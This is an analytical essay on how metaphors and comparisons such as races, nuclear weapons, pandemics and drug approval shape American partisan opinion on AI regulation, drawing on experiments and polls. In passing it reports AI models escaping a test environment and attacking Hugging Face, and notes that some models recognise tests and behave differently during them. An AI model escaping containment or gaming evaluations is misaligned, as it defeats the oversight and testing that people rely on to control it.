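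Thibodeau and Boroditsky point out that these effects were larger than the difference between the parties, which was about eight percentage points. They also found that in experiments 2 and 4, 63% of answers from Democrats and independents fitted the metaphor they had read, but only 49% of answers from Republicans did. About half would fit by chance, so the metaphors seem not to have affected Republicans.

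That could affect polarization. Republicans already favored enforcement more than Democrats did, so the beast metaphor would bring Democrats closer to them, and the virus metaphor would move Democrats further away. But only 85 Republicans took part in those two experiments, too few to show how Republicans in general respond to metaphors.

### A failed follow-up

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, noticed that the original experiments had no neutral version. Without one, nobody could tell whether the beast metaphor had made people tougher on crime, the virus metaphor had made them softer, or both. They added a version that began "Crime is a problem". They also suspected that later phrases in the report, such as "defense systems have weakened", were reinforcing the metaphors, so they wrote versions without those phrases.

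They ran four experiments, one with 253 people in the Netherlands and three in the United States with 259, 252 and 1,026 people. Participants ranked five policies, and the metaphor had no detectable effect on their preferences in any of the four experiments. In the largest, 53% of those who read about a beast put an enforcement policy first, compared with 55% of those who read about a virus and 56% of those who read only about a "problem". The supporting phrases made no difference either.

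Reading about crime did move people towards enforcement in the two experiments that asked for their preferences both before and after the report. This happened whichever word the report used for crime, so the metaphor apparently made no difference.

Steen and colleagues used a list of policies, whereas the first two experiments in 2011 let people answer in their own words. That doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, a 2013 study by Thibodeau and Boroditsky, found an effect with listed policies too. *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* reports that the two researchers later replicated their results. It also argues, reasonably, that public opinion on an issue like crime changes over time, so the same metaphor may not always have the same effect.

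In the largest experiment by Steen and colleagues, roughly 350 people read each version, so the margin of error for the difference between beast and virus was about seven points. The result is hard to reconcile with the original difference of 17 or 18 points, at least when people choose from a list, but the experiment could easily have missed an effect of three or four points.

### How large are the effects of metaphors?

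Other research would also lead one to expect an effect of a few points. *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor*, a review of older experiments, found a correlation of 0.07 between using a metaphor instead of literal language and changing people's attitudes, which means the metaphor accounted for about half of one per cent of the variation in attitudes. The correlation was highest, at 0.42, when a message used a single new metaphor early on to describe a familiar subject.

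Newer experiments on political subjects had similar results. Across 91 of them, with 34,783 participants in total, messages with a metaphor were 0.11 standard deviations more persuasive than messages without one. That is a shift of about four percentage points on a yes-or-no question where opinion is evenly split.

The average effect was only 0.04, or less than two points, when researchers changed just the wording, as in the crime reports. It was 0.22, or about nine points, when a metaphor shaped the whole message, as in a news story that covers an election as a strategic contest. Such a story also gives readers different information from one about the candidates' policies, so the metaphor may not account for the whole effect.

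The effects were larger on beliefs than on attitudes such as support for a policy, and there was no clear effect on what people intended to do. Effects also tended to be larger in journal articles than in dissertations, conference papers and books, so the true averages may be somewhat lower. FrameWorks' "echo" metaphor for biased AI fits this pattern, since it had no clear effect unless the message also mentioned power.

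AI could be an exception, though it isn't clear whether metaphors would matter more or less for it. The older review found that metaphors work best for familiar subjects. Steen and colleagues mention the opposite possibility, that metaphors work only when readers need them to understand an unfamiliar subject. Many Americans have used a chatbot but would struggle to explain how it works, so AI could count as either. Regardless, "tool" and "race" are no longer new metaphors for AI.

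### Does it matter if AI "thinks"?

Critics often object to language that attributes human abilities to AI, such as saying that a chatbot "thinks" or "hallucinates". They worry that such language makes people trust AI too much or fear it for the wrong reasons. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether this language affects readers at all.

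Between January and May 2026, American participants read seven or eight pages of articles about either large language models, the technology behind chatbots, or recommendation systems, which choose what people see on services such as Netflix. Each set of articles came in two versions. The language model articles, for example, stated either that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do" or that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading, and 718 of them passed a comprehension test on the articles.

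The researchers compared how much opinion changed in the two groups on 13 measures, including who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of AI, whether testing can make it safe, and whether it is good for society. They used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data and can provide evidence that an effect is absent or very small. For 12 measures, the evidence favoured no meaningful difference between the two groups. It was inconclusive for the other, which asked whether AI will equal human teachers.

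This evidence is useful to people who warn about loss of control, who often find it hard to describe an AI system's behaviour without words like "wants" or "tries". Such words apparently make little difference to how worried readers are about losing control. But the articles were neutral explanations of the technology. The experiment didn't compare a warning that an AI system had "schemed" to escape with the same warning in mechanical terms, and vivid words might matter more there. It also tested a general style of writing rather than specific metaphors, such as calling AI an alien or a wild animal.

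Another 97 people read articles about AI's catastrophic risks, one of which compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, they rated AI as worse for society than they had before and had less confidence in safety testing. The Bayes factors were about 147,000 for the first change and 37 for the second, meaning the data were 37 times as likely with a change in confidence as without one. The result on loss of control was inconclusive, which is surprising given what the articles were about.

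Hou and colleagues conclude that what a text tells people about AI may matter more than whether it uses human-like language. That is probably right, and it agrees with what Steen and colleagues found about crime. However, the evidence on the alarming articles is weaker, because it compares the same people before and after reading them, while the test of human-like language compared randomly assigned groups.

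The question about society was identical both times, so the change in those answers is fairly convincing. On testing and loss of control, everyone answered one set of questions before reading and a different set afterwards, so some of the apparent change could have come from the new questions. Comparing these 97 people with those who read the neutral articles would have helped to rule this out.

If the loss of confidence in testing is real, it could be awkward for campaigners. Someone who doubts that tests can make AI safe may see little point in a law that requires them, or may want something stricter. Hou and colleagues didn't ask about support for any policy, so their experiment can't show which reaction is more common.

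### The metaphors people choose themselves

In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead asked Americans for their own metaphors. Between May 2023 and August 2024, nearly 13,000 people completed the sentence "AI is like ___ because ___". The researchers used software to group the answers by meaning and then refined the groups by hand, which left 20 main metaphors.

The most common metaphors for AI were a tool and a brain, at 10% each, followed by a search engine at 9%. People also compared AI to an assistant (8%), a genie (4%), a child (4%), an animal (2%) and a god (1%). One person called it "a tame wolf" because it was "really cool" but could be dangerous. Another 57 people, or 0.5%, called it a thief, usually because they thought it stole other people's work.

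None of the 20 was a race or a war, which suggests that the metaphors in political speeches aren't the first ones that come to mind when people think about the technology itself. People may still accept those metaphors, because the question was about how AI works, and a race describes what companies and countries are doing.

The share of metaphors that treated AI as human-like also rose by 34% over the period. "Friend", "teacher" and "assistant" became more common, while "computer" and "search engine" became less common. People who called AI a brain or a god tended to trust it more and were more willing to use it, while those who called it a thief trusted it less.

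People who call AI a thief may well do so because they already distrust it, rather than distrusting it because of the metaphor. An illustrator who has lost work to an image generator has a reason both to distrust AI and to call it a thief, and she would still have that reason if she used a different metaphor. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't establish cause and effect. They still suggest that "tool" may be a more accurate metaphor for AI than "genie" or "god", and warn designers that figurative language may affect how people behave. Accuracy is a good reason to prefer a metaphor, but the survey gives little reason to expect that switching to "tool" would change anyone's trust.

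The metaphors didn't predict trust very strongly either. Age, gender, race, how often people used AI and when they answered accounted for 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 metaphors raised this to 15%, and adding measures of how warm, competent and human-like each answer made AI sound raised it to 21%. The analysis didn't include party or support for regulation, so it doesn't show whether Republicans and Democrats think of AI differently.

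### Races, wars and the missing enemy

Politicians, companies and campaigners rely more on metaphors about what is happening. In *International AI Narratives Research*, Stone (2024) analysed about 300,000 words of discussion about AI from the European Union, Britain and the United States. The sample included political leaders, legislators, civil servants, companies, academics, campaigners and members of the public commenting on social media. Stone found that the discussion relied mainly on four metaphors: a race, a journey, a war and a building.

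Companies consistently talked about a race. As Stone explains it, a race has a prize that everyone wants, and it has already begun, so nobody asks whether to run. A race can have rules, but they serve to make the winner legitimate, and the public's role is to cheer for its champion.

Campaigners and academics used many different metaphors but often talked about war, using terms such as threats, battlegrounds and ticking time bombs. Stone thinks this accidentally helps the companies, because a war needs an enemy and campaigners don't agree on who it is. Some blame executives such as Mark Zuckerberg or Sam Altman, but most people distrust big companies without considering them wicked enough to justify a war. Others blame AI itself, but Stone thinks this becomes less convincing as people get used to AI.

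He argues that people therefore look for an enemy who could plausibly fight a war, and settle on a foreign country such as China. The companies' metaphor then becomes attractive, because a country that faces a foreign rival will want its own champion to win. If he is right, a campaigner who talks about war to win support for regulation may strengthen the case against it.

The argument gives campaigners a good reason to say who they think is responsible. But it is Stone's interpretation, and an analysis of speeches and comments can't show how the words affected anyone. People may worry about China because politicians and executives tell them to, rather than because of campaigners' metaphors. Stone's findings also fit the theory imperfectly. He lists war, mythical beings, machines and transactions as the metaphors especially common among the public. "Race" is not on that list, though one might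 expect it to be if war language were leading people to the companies' view.

He also relies on the beast and virus experiment as evidence that metaphors can change which policies people prefer, and doesn't mention the follow-up by Steen and colleagues. His theory depends on metaphors being quite powerful, since people have to notice that the war lacks an enemy, supply one, and then change their minds about regulation. Most experiments have found effects too small to make this likely after a few speeches, although years of repetition could have a larger effect.

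People don't always use the race metaphor to argue for fewer rules, either. One of Stone's examples comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who told a Senate committee that, as companies "race to be the first", testing should happen at "regular checkpoints". Stone would reply, correctly, that calling for checkpoints accepts the race, but someone who wants mandatory testing might be satisfied with them.

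### Would a race with China divide the parties?

"We are in a race with China" makes the factual claim that China is also building advanced AI and could overtake the United States. The race metaphor also implies that there is a finish line, that the first country to cross it wins, and that slowing down means losing. A voter could accept the factual claim and still think that building advanced AI will end in disaster for both countries.

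The evidence is mixed on whether people respond to the race metaphor along party lines. Trump and his voters put particular weight on staying ahead, so the metaphor may already work as a party cue. But in Schiff and Schiff's email experiment, emails about competition interested legislators about as much as emails about ethics, regardless of party. Neither result shows whether talk of a race lowers support for regulation.

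A useful experiment would ask everyone about the same proposal, such as safety tests before release. One group would read only the proposal. A second would also read that China is developing advanced AI, and a third would read the same fact described as a race that America must win. Comparing the second and third groups would isolate the metaphor's effect, and comparing them separately for Democrats and Republicans would show whether it divides the parties. Adding a version about a war with no named enemy would also test Stone's theory.

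Whether a metaphor changes what people want done about AI may depend on the rule they are asked about. A Republican who wants America to win the AI race might oppose a pause but favour security standards that stop China from stealing American models. An experiment that asked only about "regulation" would not show this difference.

### When a metaphor becomes a legal category

A metaphor that changes few voters' minds can still matter if it persuades a judge. Opinion research measures a metaphor's average effect on thousands of people, but one judge's decision about what AI most resembles can determine which rules apply to everyone.

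In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, Matthijs Maas collects 55 analogies for AI, from "brain" and "alien" to "weapon" and "the new electricity". He argues that these analogies influence what inventors build, what academics study, which problems reach the political agenda, how policymakers understand them, and how legislators and courts respond. Judges often use analogies to extend the rules for an older technology to a new one. This takes less time and effort than writing new rules, and it avoids reopening old arguments about what the law is for.

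*Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy*, in The Regulatory Review, summarizes one of Maas's cases, which concerns Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. Congress passed this law in 1996 to protect websites from liability for illegal content that other people post, but the protection doesn't cover anyone who helps create the content. A company will probably be immune if a court decides that its chatbot is like a search engine, which finds what others have written, but it can be liable for what the chatbot produces if the court decides that the chatbot is more like an author.

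Comparing a chatbot to an "author" rather than a "search engine" could decide whether a company has to pay for the harm its chatbot does, though voters might barely notice the difference. But the metaphor may not decide the case, because a judge who already thinks the company should pay can choose an analogy that supports that outcome. Maas's cases show that analogies and legal outcomes go together, which is weaker evidence of an effect than an experiment would provide.

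The wording of a law can matter in a similar way. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) objects to laws in which AI tools "make" decisions, because this wording hides the people who chose the data, set the thresholds and decided to act on the output. It recommends naming the company or agency responsible. Hou and colleagues' experiment is evidence against one version of this worry, since human-like language didn't noticeably change whom ordinary readers held responsible. But a company's lawyer reads a statute much more carefully than a survey respondent reads an article, and has a motive to look for wording that lets the company avoid responsibility.

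The most important legal metaphor for people worried about alignment may be AI as a product, though it hardly sounds like a metaphor. It is familiar, offends neither party, and brings AI under existing safety laws. Maas warns that it can also lead regulators to overlook risks that arise while a system is still in development. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during a test, not while a customer was using them, so a law that covered only products on the market might not have applied.

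## Which comparisons with other dangers reach across parties?

Calling AI a product compares it with things that governments already regulate. Campaigners also compare it with nuclear weapons, pandemics, climate change and risky virus research. Each comparison suggests a different policy, and Democrats and Republicans already disagree about some of these dangers. Polls show fairly well how the parties see these dangers and which AI rules they support, but they are much weaker evidence on whether a comparison changes anyone's mind about AI.

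### A sentence about pandemics and nuclear war

The best-known comparison is in the *Statement on AI Risk*, released in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. Its single sentence calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks", and it gives pandemics and nuclear war as examples of those risks. The signatories include the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, kept the statement short so that experts who disagreed on specifics could all sign, according to HOLO's *AI Poses Extinction Risk, Industry Leaders Warn in Open Letter*.

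Hendrycks explained both comparisons in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). He wanted people to have the conversations that nuclear scientists had before they built the atomic bomb, and pointed out that countries had since cooperated to reduce the risk of nuclear war. He said pandemics "were not on the public's radar before COVID-19", so it wasn't too early to prepare for AI. The release gives no reason for leaving out climate change, although it lists climate scientists among the signatories.

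Readers of *Statement on AI Extinction*, a forum post announcing the statement, suggested some reasons. One thought many people would refuse to put AI on a par with climate change. Another expected attacks from both sides in the United States, because the left would think the signatories didn't care enough about the climate and the right, believing climate change was fake, would conclude that AI risk was too. These are guesses, so they don't show what the center had in mind.

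Rethink Priorities polled 2,407 American adults a few days after the release and estimated that 59% agreed with the statement and 26% disagreed. It cautioned that people who agreed might not support any particular policy, and that people who disagreed might still want something done about AI.

They then asked a new sample to explain their answers. Of those who disagreed, 36% said other priorities were more important, and many of them mentioned climate change. Younger dissenters pointed to other priorities more often than older ones did (43% versus 28%). About 22% said AI wasn't a threat yet. Others objected to the comparison itself, including one who wrote that AI is "not nuclear war bad".

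Some of this disagreement may come from the word "alongside". Rethink Priorities points out that it could mean AI is just as important as nuclear war, or only that it belongs on the same list. The press release encouraged the first reading with a headline that put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". A person who considers AI dangerous, but less so than nuclear war, could accept only the second reading.

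The statement didn't mention climate change, but one critic brought it up anyway. Vice's *AI CEOs Say AI Poses Risk of Extinction* reports that some researchers thought the statement distracted from AI's existing harms, and it quotes a critic who complained about putting AI "on the same level as climate change and pandemics".

The poll can't show whether the comparison won or lost support, because everyone read the same sentence. To find out, researchers could end the sentence after "global priority" for some people and add a comparison with nuclear war, pandemics or climate change for others. Rethink Priorities also recommends studying how people receive different comparisons.

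Rethink Priorities' *US public attitudes towards artificial intelligence* describes a 2025 survey that didn't repeat the statement but included a related test. Some respondents rated their agreement with a statement of concern about harms such as biased algorithms and privacy violations. Others rated a version that also put those harms ahead of more speculative ones. On a scale from −3 to +3, average agreement was 1.4 for the first version and 1.0 for the second.

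People who worried about one kind of AI risk also tended to worry about the other, so they may have disliked having to choose. The center's statement doesn't ask anyone to put AI ahead of nuclear war, so its comparison may not put people off in the same way. But the result is a reason to avoid claiming that AI matters more than a danger the audience already takes seriously.

### How the parties rank the dangers

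An August 2025 poll of 1,128 adults for YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked respondents to choose up to three dangers they thought were most likely to cause human extinction.

| Danger | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 56% | 55% | 1 point |
| Climate change | 56% | 12% | 44 points |
| A pandemic | 35% | 19% | 16 points |
| An asteroid | 19% | 25% | 6 points |
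| AI or robots | 12% | 18% | 6 points |

The gap in the last row doesn't show that Republicans fear AI more than Democrats do. Its margin of error is about seven points, and most Democrats had used one of their three choices on climate change. An April 2023 poll that allowed only one choice doesn't show it either. In that poll, 3% of Democrats and 6% of Republicans picked AI, but Rethink Priorities thought that some Republicans had ended up choosing AI because they didn't consider climate change a likely cause.

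The gap on pandemics is harder to explain away, since Democrats chose them more often despite having fewer choices left. The poll also measured only what people fear, and people who are equally afraid of nuclear war can disagree completely about what to do with nuclear weapons.

### Nuclear weapons

AI resembles nuclear weapons in that a few organizations are building something that could kill enormous numbers of people, and some of the builders are worried about it. The comparison is weaker on alignment, because a nuclear weapon has no goals and somebody has to decide to launch it. A listener who takes the comparison literally could conclude that AI is safe as long as responsible people control it, which people worried about alignment doubt.

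One commenter on the Alignment Forum's copy of *Statement on AI Extinction* raised the opposite objection, that comparing AI to nuclear war understates the danger from AI because nuclear war can't cause extinction. Most of the public would disagree, since nuclear war was the most common answer in the YouGov poll.

The comparison suggests treaties and inspections, as Hendrycks intended. That could put off Republicans. In a May 2026 poll of 1,002 registered voters (Fox News, 2026), about six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI, while about six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently. Yet majorities of both parties have supported an international agency for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Republicans may dislike coordination in general more than inspectors with a specific job.

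The history of nuclear weapons could also lead a listener to favor a very different policy, in which America tries to build powerful AI before China does. The United States built the bomb partly because it feared that Germany would build one first. In Fox News' *Next generation arms race could cause 'extinction' event*, Hendrycks said "we're currently locked in an AI arms race". He meant this as a warning, but anyone who already thinks of AI as a race could hear it as a reason to hurry.

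Trump voters' relative liking for messages about weapons of mass destruction is weak evidence of how they would react to comparisons between AI and those weapons. The messages presented the weapons as one of the harms AI could cause, and a person can worry that terrorists will use AI to build a weapon without thinking that AI is like one.

### Pandemics

The pandemic comparison helps explain why people should act early. A virus can spread around the world before governments agree on a response, and an AI system that copied itself onto other computers might do the same. But a virus doesn't make plans or deliberately hide from doctors. Natural pandemics also have no maker, whereas companies choose to build AI.

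That difference affects which policies people are likely to think of. Countries prepare for pandemics by watching for outbreaks, stockpiling supplies and planning for emergencies. The equivalents for AI would be incident reporting and plans for shutting systems down. These measures are sensible, but they are designed for a danger that arrives from outside. They do little to support the demand that a company show it can control a system before releasing it.

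Americans also argued for years over masks, vaccines and school closures during Covid-19. A Republican who thinks officials overreacted may suspect that a speaker who mentions pandemics wants emergency powers. This makes pandemics a riskier comparison than nuclear war, although the risk is inferred from opinions about disease.

The center's statement mentioned both dangers, and a majority still agreed with it. A passing reference to pandemics may therefore do little harm, but a speech that treats the Covid response as a model for AI policy could be received much worse.

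### Climate change

With both climate change and AI, scientists warn that the danger will grow, companies profit from the activity that causes it, and no country can solve the problem alone. The academic review *Extinction of the human species* also treats climate change, nuclear weapons and AI as threats to civilization.

But billions of people contribute to climate change, while only a few companies build the most capable AI systems. A loss of control could also happen suddenly, whereas the climate changes gradually. A sceptical listener could point out that climate scientists have decades of measurements, while warnings about a permanent loss of control rest mostly on theory and laboratory tests.

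Comparing AI to climate change suggests limiting the dangerous activity. A treaty could cap the computing power that companies use to train AI, just as one can cap carbon emissions. This remedy is likely to repel some of the people a speaker most needs to persuade. If solution aversion applies to AI, Republicans who associate climate change with carbon taxes and regulation may become more sceptical of the danger from AI too.

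Like the YouGov poll, with its 44-point gap, a 2023 survey of 23 countries found a wide political divide over climate action in the United States. The Hill's *Broad global majorities support urgent climate action* reports that the difference between left and right was larger there than in any other country surveyed, at four times the average.

Comparing AI to climate change might make Democrats take AI more seriously, but that would mostly raise support in the party that already favours regulation more. The comparison might not achieve even that, because some of the people who rejected the center's statement saw AI as competing with climate change for attention, and one wanted resources for AI to go to climate change and social movements instead. A speaker who compared the two could annoy these people as well as Republicans.

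Leaving climate change out of the statement was probably a good choice for a general American audience, then, whatever the center's reasons. The comparison makes more sense for an audience of climate campaigners. Bill McKibben, one of the best known, signed the statement even though it omitted his cause.

### Risky virus research

In gain-of-function research, scientists change an organism to give it new abilities. The controversial experiments make a virus more contagious or deadlier, usually so researchers can prepare for a natural virus that might develop the same traits.

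Of the five comparisons, the laboratory leak comes closest to describing a loss of control. Researchers deliberately create something dangerous, promise that society will benefit, and rely on containment that could fail. If it fails, people who never agreed to the experiment bear the consequences. Nobody has to be malicious, which is hard to convey with nuclear weapons. The OpenAI models that left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face resemble a laboratory leak more than a missile launch.

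The comparison still has weaknesses. A virus doesn't try to get past a laboratory's safeguards, while a capable AI system might. Biologists also have agreed rules for containing different kinds of virus, and AI developers have nothing as settled. The public wouldn't notice if a dangerous flu experiment stopped, but many people use AI every day and would object to losing it.

People worried about alignment like the policy implications of the comparison with gain-of-function research, because the rules apply while the work is going on. Outside experts can review an experiment before it starts, inspectors can check the laboratory, and governments can halt the most dangerous work. The US government paused funding for some gain-of-function experiments from 2014 to 2017.

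Covid is the main political difficulty with comparing AI to virus research. Republican politicians have been more eager than Democratic ones to argue that the virus came from a laboratory in Wuhan, China. The comparison might therefore appeal especially to Republicans, who are less convinced than Democrats that AI should be regulated, but Democrats might suspect the speaker of attacking scientists or taking sides on where Covid came from.

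A speaker could try to get around this by using an older case that can be described without mentioning Covid. In 2011, scientists announced that they had altered bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets, and other scientists objected that an accident could start a pandemic. Many listeners would probably think of Covid anyway, so it would be worth testing both versions on each party.

### Drugs and aircraft

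Companies have to satisfy regulators that a new drug or aircraft is safe before they can sell it. A speaker can argue that AI companies should have to do the same. The comparison puts the burden of proof on the company and suggests a familiar policy, testing before release. Listeners can also accept it without believing that AI could cause human extinction.

The comparison to drug approval works less well as a description of the problem. Researchers running a drug trial know roughly what they are looking for, but nobody has a reliable test of whether a capable AI system will act as its makers intend. Some AI models can also recognize tests and behave differently during them, which a pill can't do. Official approval could therefore make people more confident in an AI system than they should be.

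American drug companies generally need clearance before they test a new drug on people, so a speaker who explains this can also apply the drug comparison to AI systems that aren't yet on the market. An equivalent rule for AI would cover dangerous tests as well as finished products.

The comparison with drug approval has the most direct polling. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked whether a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs and medical devices. An estimated 70% said yes and 21% said no. Three months earlier, Monmouth University asked nearly the same question and found 55% in favour and 41% against.

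The difference is hard to explain because the polls used different samples and AI was heavily covered in the news during the three months between them. Neither poll included a version of the question that didn't mention the FDA. An earlier poll by Harris and MITRE found that 82% supported government regulation of AI. Its question was too different for a fair comparison, but the result doesn't suggest that mentioning the FDA increases support.

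Democrats favoured the FDA-style agency more than Republicans did, but the same poll found no such difference on pausing some AI research. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may have been reacting to the government's involvement, since companies could pause voluntarily, or to the FDA's approach in particular. A comparison with aircraft might appeal more to Republicans if they object to the FDA specifically, but it wouldn't help if they object to federal agencies in general.

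People also support testing when no comparison is made. The University of Maryland asked whether AI programs that help with decisions should have to pass a government test before use. After considering arguments on both sides, including the claim that companies can respond to risks faster than the government, 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats were in favour. Republican support was strong even though respondents were told the test would check for biased decisions as well as security flaws.

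That is encouraging for the policy, but it also means the comparison with drugs may be unnecessary. If more than four in five people in both parties accept testing when a survey simply describes it, an analogy can't raise support much further. The analogy might be more useful for defending the policy against an opponent who calls it extreme, but these polls didn't cover that situation.

### The five comparisons side by side

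In the table, "measured" means pollsters asked about the point directly, and "inferred" means the entry follows from the comparison's content or from opinions about something else.

| Comparison | Policy it suggests | Party division over the thing compared | Likely appeal when applied to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Inferred: treaties and inspections, or building first | Measured: almost none on extinction risk | Inferred: similar in both parties, until the speaker proposes international coordination |
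| Pandemics | Inferred: monitoring and emergency plans | Measured: moderate on extinction risk | Inferred: somewhat weaker among Republicans |
| Climate change | Inferred: limits on computing power | Measured: very large on extinction risk | Inferred: much weaker among Republicans |
| Risky virus research | Inferred: containment rules and pauses | Inferred: divided over Covid's origin | Inferred: possibly stronger among Republicans |
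| Drugs and aircraft | Inferred: tests before release | Inferred: little disagreement about testing them | Measured for an FDA-style agency: majority support, stronger among Democrats |

Only the last entry in the final column comes from a poll about AI, and even that poll measured support for an agency, not the effect of mentioning the FDA.

### "Standards" instead of "ban"

Advocates who compare AI with regulated products often recommend the word "standards". Safe to Say, a newsletter for advocates of AI rules, suggests saying that every industry except AI meets safety standards. It also reports that, in a study of 60,000 people, replacing "ban" with "standards" changed support by 9 to 20 points. That would be a larger effect than nearly all metaphors have.

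The study wasn't about AI. Safe to Say's *Every recommendation has been stress-tested. Here's how* attributes the evidence to the Potential Energy Coalition, a non-profit marketing firm that works on climate change. The figures match those in the firm's 2023 report, *Later is Too Late*. Hadwen (2023) reports in *Review of "Later is Too Late" report produced by Potential Energy Coalition* that the firm surveyed online panel members in 23 countries between June and August 2023, with help from researchers at Yale.

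It also did more than replace one word with another. Vattenfall's *The messages that make people want action on climate change* reports that descriptions of climate policies containing "mandate", "ban" or "phaseout" averaged 9 points less support than descriptions without them, so the 20-point difference was an extreme case.

The descriptions also differed in what they proposed, as in The Hill's example of gas stoves. Worldwide, 54% supported banning them, 70% supported requiring electric stoves in their place, and about 75% agreed that new buildings should have to use better technologies as these become available. The Hill calls these "roughly the same policy", but the last one wouldn't affect existing kitchens and doesn't mention gas, so people could easily prefer it for what it would do rather than how it was described.

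So the study gives some reason to avoid "ban" when a speaker is proposing something milder. It doesn't show that the word lowers support by 9 points in a debate about AI, or that "standards" would win over Republicans. Both words describe a policy, so the study isn't evidence about whether comparing AI with drugs or nuclear weapons works.

Polls on AI policy do show a strong preference for standards over bans. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters in which most policy questions required a choice between alternatives. Voters preferred mandatory standards to an outright ban by 66% to 21%, and to no regulation by 78% to 8%.

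Support for a ban depended heavily on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute found that 57% of voters wanted to ban a local data centre with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% wanted to ban the same data centre if it came with mandatory safeguards. Both questions used the word "ban", so the word alone can't explain the 19-point difference.

An earlier poll by the institute asked people to choose between banning more powerful AI and having no regulation. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports that 48% chose the ban and 18% chose no regulation. The ban was about as popular with Republicans (48%) as with Democrats (47%).

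## Does support won through familiar harms carry over to alignment?

Most voters tell pollsters they want safety standards for AI, but getting a law passed is harder, and the law also has to address the right danger. Trippenbach and colleagues propose that campaigners talk about jobs and children to win laws that also protect people from AI systems their makers can't control. The plan rests on four premises, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

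| Premise | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Familiar harms draw in more people than extinction does | Fairly good, though much of it is about preferences |
| Their concern makes AI a political priority | Suggestive |
| Politicians respond with rules | Good for child safety, but the rules are often narrow |
| Those rules also reduce the risk of losing control | Mostly assumed |

### Making AI a priority

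The Seismic test showed which messages people preferred, but a British trial by the Social Change Lab came closer to measuring action. The March 2026 trial, described in the Effective Altruism Forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, measured how willing 3,467 adults were to act after reading about AI harms. On an index of willingness, messages about environmental harms scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

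This is decent evidence that extinction is a poor recruiting message, at least in Britain. It gives less support to the advice to talk about jobs and children, because job loss was a much less effective message than environmental harm and the trial didn't cover children's use of AI companions. Americans may also associate concern about environmental harm with Democrats, so the message that worked best in Britain could narrow the audience in America.

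Nobody has shown that messages like these make AI a political priority. AI has risen among Americans' priorities in Navigator's polls, but news about AI could explain that as easily as campaigning could. In the November midterms, about four in ten voters called the economy the country's most important issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

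A voter who fears that AI will take her job might well have answered "the economy", so this kind of question can miss some concern about AI. Local disputes can also hide that concern. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that big majorities of voters opposed building data centres in their own community. Those voters want the data centre to go somewhere else or not be built, which isn't the same as wanting anyone to check the AI systems inside it.

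### What politicians have done with the demand

Harm to children does lead to legislation. Ambrose's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) reports that state legislators have introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety. In June 2026, New York legislators voted unanimously to stop companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes a federal bill from the same month, sponsored by Republican senator John Curtis and Democratic senator Adam Schiff.

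Politicians did all this while few voters treated AI as a top issue, so a harm to children may lead to laws even if AI never becomes a national priority. That makes the plan slightly easier than its four premises suggest.

But many of the bills deal only with the harm that prompted them. Ambrose, writing for ITIF, complains that many of them copy age checks, content restrictions and blanket bans from social media rules, and would prefer transparency, parental controls and targeted safeguards. Trippenbach and colleagues want much more regulation than ITIF does, but they similarly warn that campaigns could stall at "shallow interventions" such as age limits on chatbots, which could calm the public without giving the government more ability to oversee AI.

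Something like this has already happened in the House of Representatives, which passed a package of online safety bills for young people by 267 votes to 117. *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the package omits a duty of care, which senators call essential. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. This kind of rule could most easily extend to other dangers, because it makes companies responsible for preventing harm instead of banning one product.

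A Senate committee later advanced its own proposals on addictive design and chatbots. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that several senators have called the House package "toothless", so Congress may restore the duty. But the House passed the weaker version even though child safety is one of the most popular causes a campaigner could choose.

### What the bills would do about loss of control

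People worried about alignment want a company to show that it can control a system during development and before release, and they want somebody to have the power to stop the company if it can't. Trippenbach and colleagues think anger over suicides linked to chatbots could lead to rules that help with this, such as safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers.

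The table compares four real proposals with those aims. The last column is a judgement based on what each proposal would require.

| Proposal | Main provisions | Help with loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| New York S 9051 (passed by legislators, June 2026) | No companion chatbots for under-18s; fines of up to $25,000 per violation | Almost none |
| AI Civil Rights Act (reintroduced December 2025) | Tests for discrimination before and after release | Indirect, through experience of testing |
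| Great American AI Act (House draft, June 2026) | Audits of four leading developers twice a year; three-year freeze on state AI development laws | Possibly large, depending on what the auditors check |
| Senate draft (September 2026) | Duty of care for AI companies; power to block unsafe models; override of state AI laws | Possibly large |

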